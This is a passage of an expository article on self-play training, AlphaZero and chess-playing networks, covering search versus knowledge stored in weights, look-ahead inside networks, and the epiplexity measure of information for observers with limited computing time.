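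Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, tested this with a card game for four players. One network trained against its current self, another against earlier versions of itself, and a third against a fixed program called Smart. Each then played 1,000 games against three copies of Smart, where an equally good player would win 25%:

| Training opponent | Games won against Smart |
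|---|---|
| Current self | 43.5% |
| Earlier versions | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 37.8% |

The network that had trained only against Smart did worst against it. Patwa attributes this to a fixed opponent repeatedly steering the game into the same few kinds of situation. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the gap between the top two could be luck. But training a network against the current version of itself also produced the best results against two other opponents, and did so again with a second learning method.

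A system that plays only against its current self can keep changing strategies without getting better. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who learns to beat rock with paper may next learn scissors, then rock again. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that self-play can cycle in this way and that a system may forget how to beat its earlier versions. One remedy is to train against a mixture of past versions, as the multi-drone racing policy did.

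AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly without such forgetting. This may be because every Go position has one correct value under best play, while the best choice in rock-paper-scissors depends on the opponent's habits. Drawing training examples from the latest 500,000 games, about 20 rounds of self-play, may also have helped. Success isn't guaranteed even in games of this type, however. Similar programs struggle with Nim, although its winning rule is short.

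Finally, the result of each Go game is always correct, unlike some of ImageNet's labels. The result is still weak evidence about any single position, because a player can lose from a winning position by making a mistake. As the players get stronger, they make fewer such mistakes, and the results become better evidence.

In formal mathematics, a computer can also verify each step of a proof exactly. Hassabis describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write such proofs by combining language models with AlphaZero's learning and search methods.

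### Results and training budgets

DeepMind published two training runs of AlphaGo Zero. For AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, trained a separate network for each game with the same algorithm:

| Program | Training time | Self-play games | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 22.8 million weights | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
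| AlphaGo Zero, 46.4 million weights | 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | – | won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The numbers of chess and shogi games come from the 2017 preprint on AlphaZero, which used a shorter training run for Go.

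In 2016, AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It had trained for several months, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training. When the two programs played each other, AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games, so we can be 95% confident that it had at least a 97% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of at least about 600 Elo points.

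After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero tried to capture as many stones as it could, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, it had learned the basics of which groups of stones can survive and how to control territory. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer some new ones. Ladders, which are long capturing sequences, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training.

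AlphaZero scored 57.5% against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, counting each draw as half a win. That is a lead of only about 52 Elo points, but draws are so common in chess at this level that even a clearly stronger program can't get far ahead. AlphaZero first overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and the shogi champion Elmo after two. Separate training runs reached similar strength, so the results did not depend on a lucky set of starting weights.

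All of these matches were between programs, so they show superhuman play only indirectly, through opponents that had already beaten top human players. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports a more direct test, in which Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

The training needed far more experience than any person could get. Someone who played five games of Go a day would need almost 2,700 years to play 4.9 million. Tian estimated in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* that a single graphics processor would take 15.5 years to generate that many games. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play its training games and 16 newer ones to adjust the weights. Nine hours of chess training on 5,000 chips equals about five years on one chip, and 13 days of Go training equals about 178 years.

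The computing power needed for self-play has since fallen. Braun trained a chess network with 6.32 million weights in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The run included 3.25 million games and about 100 billion simulations. With its largest search, the program scored 53% against Stockfish 13, which was limited to 200,000 positions per move, far fewer than it normally examines.

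### What the short program contains

The training program consists of the search, the network's architecture, the loss, the rule for adjusting the weights, and 15 settings. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, posted the settings in the computer chess forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018). They take up about a kilobyte of text. Only three differ between the games: the maximum length of a game, a number that sets how evenly the exploration noise is spread over the moves, and the schedule for how fast the weights change.

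The program also needs the exact rules of the game, which determine the legal moves, when a game is over and who has won. The search uses these rules to work out the position after every move it tries, so they serve as a perfect simulator, whereas MonoRace's simulator only approximated the drone.

Even in Go, the usual scoring rules don't always give a clear result during self-play. People usually stop playing once they agree on who owns which territory, but a program in training may stop before the borders are settled. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules, which give a definite result for any final position.

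The shape of the board is built into the network. Its input is a stack of 19×19 grids that show where each player's stones are now and where they were on recent moves. Most layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at every point of the board. A typical layer processes 3×3 patches and has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights. With a separate weight for every connection between all 361 points, it would need about 8.5 billion.

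This design suits Go, where a local pattern of stones means much the same almost anywhere on the board. It suits chess less well, because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in one move, but AlphaZero used it for chess anyway. AlphaGo Zero also used the symmetry of Go, in which rotating or reflecting a position produces an equivalent one, to get eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry and still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, so the symmetry was not essential.

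Other design choices mattered more. When DeepMind trained different networks on the same self-play games, a newer architecture borrowed from image recognition raised the program's rating by more than 600 Elo points. Using one network for both policy and value, instead of two, added about 600 more. These changes take only a few lines of code, but researchers needed years of experiments to find them, so the length of the training program is a poor measure of how hard it was to discover.

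A version that runs fast enough to be useful is longer than the published outline, but the extra code adds speed rather than chess strategy. Lai explained that DeepMind released detailed pseudocode rather than its own program, which was closely tied to Google's internal systems. Braun wrote the search in C++ because Python would have left the graphics processors idle.

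## How much of the strength comes from search

AlphaZero searches before every move of a match as well as during training, so its strength comes partly from knowledge stored in its weights and partly from computation during play. The search itself needs hardly any storage, so a program that gets more of its strength from search has to store less knowledge.

### One network with more and more search

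Braun measured how much search contributes to the strength of his chess network, whose 6.32 million weights take up about 25 megabytes. He kept the weights fixed and varied the number of simulations per move. Without search, the program played the policy's most probable move. The opponents were copies of Stockfish 13 limited to a fixed number of positions per move. Each match had 100 games, with both sides playing each of 50 openings once as White and once as Black.

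| Simulations per move | Elo | 95% interval | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | 1,608–1,710 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 2,400–2,512 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 2,875–2,977 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 3,065–3,163 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 3,206–3,297 | 137 |

Search added 1,593 points, and half of that gain came from the first 100 simulations. Braun estimates that 100,000 simulations take less than five seconds on one consumer graphics card.

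Each doubling of the search adds about 141 points between 100 and 1,000 simulations, but only about 41 between 10,000 and 100,000. Some of this decline may come from draws, which made up 56 of the 100 games against the strongest opponent.

The ratings are less certain than the intervals in the table imply. Braun calculated each rating from the program's score and its opponent's rating, using the Elo formula. For example, a score of 53% against an opponent rated 3,230 gives 3,251. The opponents' ratings come from a calibration of Stockfish 13 that Meloni published in 2021, and the intervals leave out any errors in it. Braun also played a second match at each level against a weaker or stronger Stockfish. The two matches gave ratings only four points apart at 100,000 simulations, but 128 points apart at 100 simulations, which is more than the interval suggests.

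The program also examined 16 positions at a time in its deepest searches to keep the graphics card busy. This makes each search slightly worse, and it lowered the program's rating by about 45 points in a test with 1,000 simulations. No people took part, so we can't tell from this scale how the program would do against a grandmaster. Still, errors of a hundred points or so are small compared with a gain of almost 1,600.

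### Replacing weights with search

Braun also trained a smaller network on positions and search results from the larger network's self-play. The smaller network had about 470,000 weights, 13.4 times fewer than the larger one, and reached 2,697 Elo with 10,000 simulations per move and 2,873 with 100,000.

Both networks played Stockfish, which examined 20,000 positions per move. The large network scored 67% with 1,000 simulations. The small one, which has a thirteenth as many weights, scored 73% with 100,000 simulations, so the extra search more than made up for its smaller size.

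When searches were shallow, a small network needed less extra search to match a larger one. An earlier small network of almost the same size matched its larger teacher when it ran 850 simulations per move and the teacher ran 64, about 13 times as many. The two networks then did the same total amount of arithmetic. But the small network did not run 13 times as fast, because the program also has to manage the search tree and move data to and from the graphics card. The small network completed 186 simulations in the time the teacher needed for 64, and with that many it trailed by 166 points.

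### Chess programs of four kilobytes

Some chess programs are far smaller, though they serve here as a comparison and not as examples of small neural networks. The Top Chess Engine Championship, a series of online tournaments between programs, has held an event that limited entries to 4,096 bytes, a tenth of the size of MonoRace's control network. According to Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k*, the two best entrants, ice4 and 4ku, had ratings above 3,000 and also competed in the regular season.

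In *4ku*, developer kz04px gives the program's size as 3,937 bytes, which covers a launch script with the compressed source code attached. The script unpacks and compiles the code each time the program starts, so the compiler and decompression software don't count towards the limit. kz04px saved more space by removing comments, unnecessary spaces and most options.

Neither Chessdom nor kz04px mentions a neural network. Programs of this size usually combine alpha–beta search with a hand-written formula that scores a position, for example by adding up the values of the pieces. The search applies this formula to positions several moves ahead and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move.

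Alpha–beta search saves time by skipping lines that cannot change the decision. Suppose the program has found that move A keeps the game even, and then finds that one reply to move B wins the program's queen. It can skip all other replies to B, because B is already worse than A.

A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side leads to about 729 million (30⁶) positions. If the program always examines the best move first, alpha–beta search gives the same answer after scoring only about 54,000 of them. Real programs can't order the moves perfectly, but by guessing which moves are best they still avoid much of the work. The formula that scores positions can be crude because the search finds most of the captures and checkmates that the formula misses.

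### The 64-kilobyte contest

In November 2024, the International Chess Federation (FIDE) and Google opened a contest on Kaggle for chess programs that need little computing power and memory. *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (Pope, 2024), a forum thread, summarises the limits as 64 kilobytes for the program, 5 megabytes of memory and one processor core.

The chess programmer H. G. Muller predicted that only alpha–beta search with a hand-written formula had any chance of winning. Richard Delorme understood the 64-kilobyte limit to apply to compressed source code, and thought that even Stockfish would fit if it used its old hand-written formula instead of its network. Both wrote at the start of the contest, so their comments are not evidence about the winning programs.

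The size limit alone did not rule out a neural network. shubhxho's *Sable* describes a 30,512-byte network that does all the position scoring for a chess program, without a hand-written formula. It has 934 inputs and 32 hidden units, which the program uses twice, once from each player's point of view, to produce 64 numbers that go to one of eight outputs. That makes 934 × 32 + 64 × 8 = 30,400 weights, or about one byte per weight. The network learned its scores from the program's own search, much as Braun's small network learned from a larger one's.

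### The network inside Stockfish

Sable's network is a small efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), the type that Stockfish uses. It outputs only a value, and alpha–beta search chooses the move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues explain in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that the network in Stockfish 16 learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish that relied on human chess knowledge. Its design sacrifices some accuracy for speed because the search has to score a huge number of positions.

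The speed comes from the first layer. The standard input has 768 numbers, one for each combination of six kinds of piece, two colours and 64 squares. Each number is 1 if that piece is on that square and 0 otherwise. With 30 pieces on the board, each unit in the first layer adds up only 30 weights.

When a knight moves from b1 to c3, only two of the 768 inputs change. The program subtracts the weight for a knight on b1 from each unit's total and adds the weight for a knight on c3. This takes two operations per unit instead of 30. The later layers are small, so they add little computation. Alpha–beta search moves between positions that differ by a single move, so the program can use this shortcut at almost every step. Stockfish's networks have many more weights than Sable's, but most of them aren't used in any given update.

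Stockfish relies on quick, rough scores for many positions, while AlphaZero and similar programs use slower, better scores for fewer. On Braun's scale, Stockfish 13 is rated only 1,700 when it examines 1,000 positions per move, compared with 2,925 for Braun's program with 1,000 simulations. Stockfish needs about 50,000 positions per move to reach the same level.

Both approaches work at the highest level. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish had a rating of 3,652 on a public list of chess programs in April 2026, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, had a rating of 3,444. These ratings are on a different scale from Braun's.

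### Playing without search

Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind instead tried to put as much of the strength as possible into the weights. Their largest network has 270 million weights, which take up about 1.1 gigabytes. It is a transformer, the design most language models use, in which each part of the input can draw information from every other part.

Stockfish 16 generated the training data by estimating the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one at a time. The network learned to predict these estimates. During a game, it scores each legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score without examining any replies.

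Ruoss and colleagues then held a tournament between their networks and programs trained by self-play:

| Program | Weights | Elo without search | Elo with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, small | 9 million | 2,025 | – |
| Ruoss and colleagues, medium | 136 million | 2,259 | – |
| Ruoss and colleagues, large | 270 million | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 27.6 million | 1,992 | 2,470 |
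| Leela Chess Zero | – | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The ratings for AlphaZero and Leela without search come from using the value network to score each position one move ahead. Increasing the number of weights thirtyfold added 274 points to the networks of Ruoss and colleagues, while 400 simulations added 478 points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela. AlphaZero with search had about a tenth as many weights as the largest searchless transformer and still beat it. The programs also differed in their training and inputs, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. But the largest transformer also finished 412 points behind Stockfish when Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per legal move, the setting used to produce the transformer's training data.

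More recent networks store chess knowledge more efficiently. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with 191 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate part of the input. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer arranged the squares in a line, which put opposite corners of the board furthest apart, even though a bishop can travel between them in one move. The Chessformer network instead learns how strongly to connect each pair of squares, and adjusts the connections to the position.

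Chessformer reached 2,374 Elo when it chose its move in a single pass through the network, and 2,466 when it scored every legal move. Monroe and colleagues set their scale so that the 270-million-weight transformer again had 2,299. The single-pass version was stronger than that transformer and used about a fiftieth of the computation per move. The version that scores every move was about as strong as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, although the two ratings come from separate tournaments. Better weights also help programs that search. Inside the full Leela program, Chessformer added more than 100 points compared with an older network of similar size.

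These networks choose moves without searching, but they learned from programs that search. Chessformer trained on self-play games in which Leela had examined 600 positions per move. Much of the computation is therefore done during training instead of during the game, and the weights store an approximation of its results.

The approximation gets worse when the solution is longer. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tested Chessformer in a single pass on positions with a forced checkmate. It solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates require more correct moves in a row, which explains only part of the decline. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If these mates in four were as hard on average as the ones tested, the network found the first move of a mate in five only about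 75% of the time.

Miłosz and colleagues also tried to improve the network through self-play without search. Their best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. Another version, trained only on chess puzzles, raised its puzzle score from 93.9% to 96.8% but lost 258 points in actual play, so puzzle scores can be a misleading measure of strength. The 270-million-weight transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles in its own tests, almost the same as AlphaZero with search, but finished 171 points behind it in the tournament.

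### Why one program had two ratings

The 270-million-weight transformer had a rating of 2,895 against people on the chess website Lichess, but 2,299 against other programs there. Between two players on the same scale, a gap that large would give the stronger one an expected score of 97%. Ruoss and colleagues used the Lichess rating against programs to set the tournament scale, so the transformer's identical tournament rating of 2,299 doesn't independently confirm it.

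They suggest that the gap arises partly because most people on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the two groups have largely separate ratings. The transformer also made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than people do.

The remaining reason is that people tend to resign in hopeless positions, while programs play on, and the transformer was bad at finishing won games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. In a winning position, the program could therefore switch between plans without carrying any of them out. To limit this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the transformer gave all five of its best moves winning chances above 99% and Stockfish's evaluations confirmed this. The program therefore had some help from search, but only in games it was already winning.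 The researchers did not measure how much each reason contributed.

Ruoss and colleagues describe the 2,895 rating as grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues think this goes beyond the evidence, and prefer "master". The networks have played people only in online blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and in a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2,100. People's online ratings are usually well above their ratings in ordinary tournaments. Blitz also gives people little time to calculate, which probably favours a program that chooses its moves without search. Nobody has tested these networks against people in long games.

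### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays without search might still work out future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in a Leela network with 109 million weights and 15 layers, using 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers made a small change to the position that affected the best move, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the network's intermediate results for one square in one layer from the changed version into the original run. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, the results they replaced must have contained information the network needed.

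The square of White's second move, h4 in the example, was unusually important, although nothing happens there until two moves later. Across all the puzzles, replacing the tenth layer's results for this square had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the square of White's first move and the one that the researchers had changed, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only about 37%.

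Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often passes information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. A simple program they trained to read White's second move from the network's intermediate results was right 92% of the time.

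This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, at least in these puzzles. But the researchers chose difficult puzzles with one clear solution. In 83% of them, the opponent answered the first move by moving to the same square, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether the same network looks further ahead. He found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, although those of the fourth were faint. In positions with two equally good plans, disturbing the network's activations at the square of a later move in one plan often made it favour the other, so it seems to consider more than one line of play. Cruz could not determine whether this is real planning or a sophisticated form of pattern matching.

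Ruoss and colleagues found indirect evidence that the number of steps inside a network matters. They compared networks with about the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. Networks with two and four layers solved 55% and 41% of the test puzzles, while those with eight, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80%. A single pass therefore involves useful computation as well as stored knowledge. Adding layers beyond eight didn't help much, however, whereas a search can continue for as long as the program has time.

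*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a network's learned preferences can override the result of its internal look-ahead. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a larger Leela network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the error to the network giving too much weight to a defensive concern about one of White's pawns. Even a very short search would correct this mistake, because the program would try the queen move and detect checkmate from the rules.

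## Where the knowledge in the weights comes from

AlphaZero's chess network plays reasonably well even without search, so its weights must contain a lot of chess knowledge. The weights take up about 110 megabytes, but Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes. Besides the rules, the training program includes a search and a learning rule but no human games, so it isn't obvious where the knowledge came from.

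### The paradox

According to the standard mathematics of information, the training program could not have produced that much. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, obeys the inequality

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here x is a string, f is a computation that turns x into another string, and c is a constant that depends on neither. The inequality holds because a few lines of code can feed the output of the shortest program for x into the shortest program for f. The combined program outputs f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) can't be longer than it.

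For AlphaZero, x is the rules of chess plus the training settings and a starting number for the random choices, f is the training algorithm, and f(x) is the weights. If x and f together took up 50 kilobytes, the complexity of the weights would be at most about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-thousandth of the size of the weights file. A real training run on thousands of chips also depends on random variations in timing that no short program reproduces, but those variations contain no chess knowledge.

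Claude Shannon's older theory measures information by entropy, the average number of bits needed to report the outcome of a random process. A deterministic program without random input has only one possible output, so the entropy of that output is zero. If the input is random, processing it can't raise the entropy: H(f(X)) ≤ H(X).

The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives a similar example from mathematics. A short program can go through all strings of symbols and print those that the proof checker Lean accepts. Given enough time, it would print every theorem that has a proof in Lean. The full set of these theorems therefore has a very short description, but having the program doesn't replace knowing mathematics.

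The paradox arises because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. For anyone with limited time, having AlphaZero's training code is very different from having the trained network.

Researchers had earlier tried to separate structure from noise with a measure called sophistication, which counts only the bits needed to describe a set of strings in which a given string is typical. A random string is typical of the set of all strings of its length. That set takes few bits to describe, so the random string has low sophistication. But this measure also ignores running time, so AlphaZero's weights still have almost no sophistication.

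Simply adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't work. Finzi and colleagues show that the "structure" of every string could then be the same small program, an interpreter that runs any code it receives and stops when time is up. All the differences between strings would be in the code, which counts as data, so every string would have the same tiny sophistication.

### Information for an observer with limited time

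Finzi and colleagues start instead from two-part description length, but they allow only models that run within a time limit T. Let X be a random source of data, such as a large collection of chess games. Each candidate program P must be able to generate data and to calculate the probability of any given data, both within T steps. The best program is the one with the smallest total:

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

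The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. At the minimum, each term has its own name:

S_T(X) = |P*| is the epiplexity

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)] is the time-bounded entropy

In the earlier example of a repeating sequence with 100 random errors, the epiplexity would be the 344 bits for the repeating rule, and the time-bounded entropy would be the 1,400 bits for the list of errors, provided that no other program within the time limit gave a shorter total description. Only the rule helps with the next sequence from the same source.

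A pseudorandom generator shows how much the time limit matters. It stretches a short random seed into a long sequence, for example by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, find one that produces the sequence, and describe the sequence with those 256 bits plus the generator's code.

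A fast observer can't do this. By definition, no fast test can reliably tell the output of a secure generator from coin tosses, and a fast program that predicted the output noticeably better than chance would be such a test. The best fast model therefore treats every bit as a coin toss. It is very short and leaves practically all of the million bits unexplained. The sequence has almost no epiplexity and a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million bits, and Finzi and colleagues prove that the same holds for every secure generator. Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it.

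For an observer with limited computing time, the deterministic program has turned 256 bits of randomness into about a million bits. This is possible because some functions are easy to compute but too slow to reverse in practice. With unlimited time, the difference disappears, since anyone can reverse a function by trying every input. But the new information is useless because a pseudorandom sequence has no structure that the limited observer can learn. Computation can explain AlphaZero only if it also creates structure that can be learned.

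### Three rules that differ by one byte

Finzi and colleagues looked for such structure in elementary cellular automata. Each automaton has a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a rule that sets every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Each rule is named after the number its eight bits represent in binary, so Rule 30 is 00011110.

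The researchers trained transformers to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like 48 steps later. They started from random rows and first ran the rule for 1,000 steps to get past the atypical early patterns. The networks had one to nine layers and were 16 to 512 units wide. The measurements come from a test set of 100 million output cells, or about 1.6 million rows.

| Rule | How a cell changes | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
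|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | It takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | fell quickly, then levelled off | low | low |
| 30 | It copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour are both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | did not improve | high | low |
| 54 | It flips if at least one neighbour is 1 | kept falling slowly | medium | high |

Rule 15 is easy because each step only moves the whole pattern one place to the right and flips every bit. After 48 steps the flips have cancelled out, so the network only has to copy the row with a shift. Under rule 30, the networks found no regularities they could use. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and the networks kept learning more of these regularities as training went on. The programs that generated the three data sets differed by only one byte, so a program's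 length is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from its output.

These results depend heavily on using a transformer as the observer. Running any of the three rules for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 lookups in a table with eight entries. A few lines of code could therefore predict all three perfectly, with much less arithmetic than the networks use. If any fast program counts as a possible model, as in the definition above, all three rules have low epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy.

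Finzi and colleagues allow for narrower definitions, in which the model must be a network of a given type. They also list the fixed architecture as a source of error but expect it to matter little in most cases. Here the architecture changes the result completely. The high value for rule 54 shows how much structure a transformer learns when it must directly predict the state 48 steps ahead, and the failure on rule 30 shows only that the transformers tested could not do this. Transformers predicted rule 30 perfectly when the target was only four or eight steps ahead.

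### Why a limited observer needs a longer theory

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three are. These two rules produce many recognisable objects. Blocks stay put, blinkers alternate between two shapes, gliders travel diagonally, and glider guns send out an endless stream of gliders.

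Predicting what a Game of Life grid of a million cells will look like after 400 steps takes 400 million updates if you apply the rules directly. If you recognise a glider, you know that it moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it will have moved 100 cells diagonally by then if nothing is in its way. This takes hardly any computation, but you need to know what a glider looks like, how fast it moves and what happens when it hits a block or another glider. A catalogue of objects and collisions is much longer than the game's two rules. Only observers without enough time to apply the rules directly need the catalogue, and they can't predict much without it.

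Finzi and colleagues turn this into a formal definition of emergence. A system meets the definition if two observers with different time limits need programs of about the same length to predict a single step, but the observer with less time needs a longer program to predict many steps. This difference in length must grow without limit as the grid gets larger. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, but they tested the idea with rule 54.

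In this test, some transformers predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly. Others wrote out every fourth row on the way, 16 rows in all, and the researchers counted the extra bits and computation this required. With a small computing budget, the direct method gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step method suddenly became better, and the total description length and epiplexity both dropped sharply. The step-by-step networks had probably learned the rule itself and no longer needed the catalogue. Writing out only two, four or eight rows brought no advantage.

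Chess fits this pattern. The rules determine the value of every position, just as the rules of the Game of Life determine every future grid, but calculating those values by brute force would take far too long. Players with limited time rely on knowledge that doesn't appear in the rules, such as the fact that a rook is usually worth more than a bishop. On this account, the information in AlphaZero's weights comes from the computation done during self-play. The objection about rule 30 is also weaker here, because no computer can run the short program for perfect chess.

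The theory gets shorter when the player has more time for each move, as it did for rule 54. The four-kilobyte chess program 4ku needs so little stored knowledge because it searches. So strong chess doesn't require megabytes in general, even if a network that picks its moves in a single pass does.

Finzi and colleagues did not measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games, so the argument about AlphaZero rests on analogy. Their definition also assumes a fixed source of data, but self-play games change as the network improves. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies epiplexity to language models that generate their own training data. It argues that this data must be neither too simple nor too hard for the current model, which could otherwise learn little structure from it. This would help explain why an opponent of equal strength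 is useful in self-play.

### Predicting can be harder than generating

A network that predicts data may need abilities that the program generating the data lacks. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit has to solve the case.

Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this with rule 30. They removed up to five cells from the start of a 32-cell row and trained a transformer to predict the complete row four steps later. The program that made the data only applied the rule and deleted cells, but the network had to infer what was missing. It eventually predicted as well as possible, but the computation this took grew exponentially with the number of missing cells. The researchers think the network tries every combination of values for the missing cells and rules out those that don't fit the cells it has already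 seen. Epiplexity also increased with the number of missing cells.

In another experiment, the network had to predict a sequence of 512 symbols drawn from a table that gave the probability of each of eight symbols following each of the others. The network could look up the probabilities when the whole table was visible, but had to estimate them from the sequence so far when the whole table was hidden. Epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was hidden, because the network then had to learn both methods.

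The same researchers also tested whether the order of the data matters. In classical theory it makes no difference, since learning x and then y provides the same total information as learning y and then x:

H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y)

Researchers took games from the chess website Lichess and wrote each one in two ways. One version listed the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. If the moves come first, the network can find the final position simply by applying them in order. If the position comes first, the network has to infer which moves could have led to it. The researchers trained transformers with 1 million to 160 million weights on up to about 5 billion characters of each version.

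When the final position came first, the games were harder to predict (higher time-bounded entropy) and the networks learned more structure from them (higher epiplexity). Networks trained with small computing budgets showed no difference, probably because they learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

To test whether the extra structure was useful, the researchers took one 10-million-weight network from each version and trained both further on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the one trained with the position first was clearly more accurate at sorting positions into nine classes based on Stockfish's evaluation.

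The format of the tasks could also explain this result. The evaluation task begins with a written position, like the games in the position-first version, while the other network had seen positions only at the end. The puzzles begin with a list of moves, which may have helped the other network. A fairer test would present each task in both formats.

### Counting the bits in a trained network

No one can search through all programs to find the best one, so in practice researchers have to estimate epiplexity from neural networks. A network's file size is a poor estimate, because a huge network trained on three examples still has a huge file. Finzi and colleagues instead estimate it from the training process, using two methods.

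The simpler one, prequential coding, uses the loss curve. At each step i, the network predicts a new piece of data Zᵢ before training on it. After M steps, the estimate is

|P| ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

where Pᵢ is the network at step i and P_M is the final network. This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss on four successive pieces of data is 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the final network would need 2 bits for each, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. For random data the loss never falls, and for very simple data it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

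This method has a logical gap because both sums are upper limits on the true description lengths, and the difference between two upper limits is not an upper limit. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method that produces an actual code from which anyone could rebuild the network.

The method uses two networks, a teacher that trains on real data and a student whose description length the researchers want to measure in bits. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate training examples from a fixed random seed. The teacher's probabilities determine which candidate to accept, so that the accepted examples look like the teacher's output. The code records the number of the accepted candidate, and the student trains on that example. Someone who has the student's initial weights, the seed and the list of numbers can repeat the process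 and get exactly the same student.

Each number costs roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the teacher's probabilities Q are from the student's probabilities P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₓ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)]

If the two networks agree, the first candidate can be used, and the step takes almost no bits. If the teacher accepts only one particular example, which the student generates one time in eight, the step takes about log₂ 8 = 3 bits, plus a small overhead. The code therefore grows only with what the student still has to learn from the teacher, and random details of the training data add very little.

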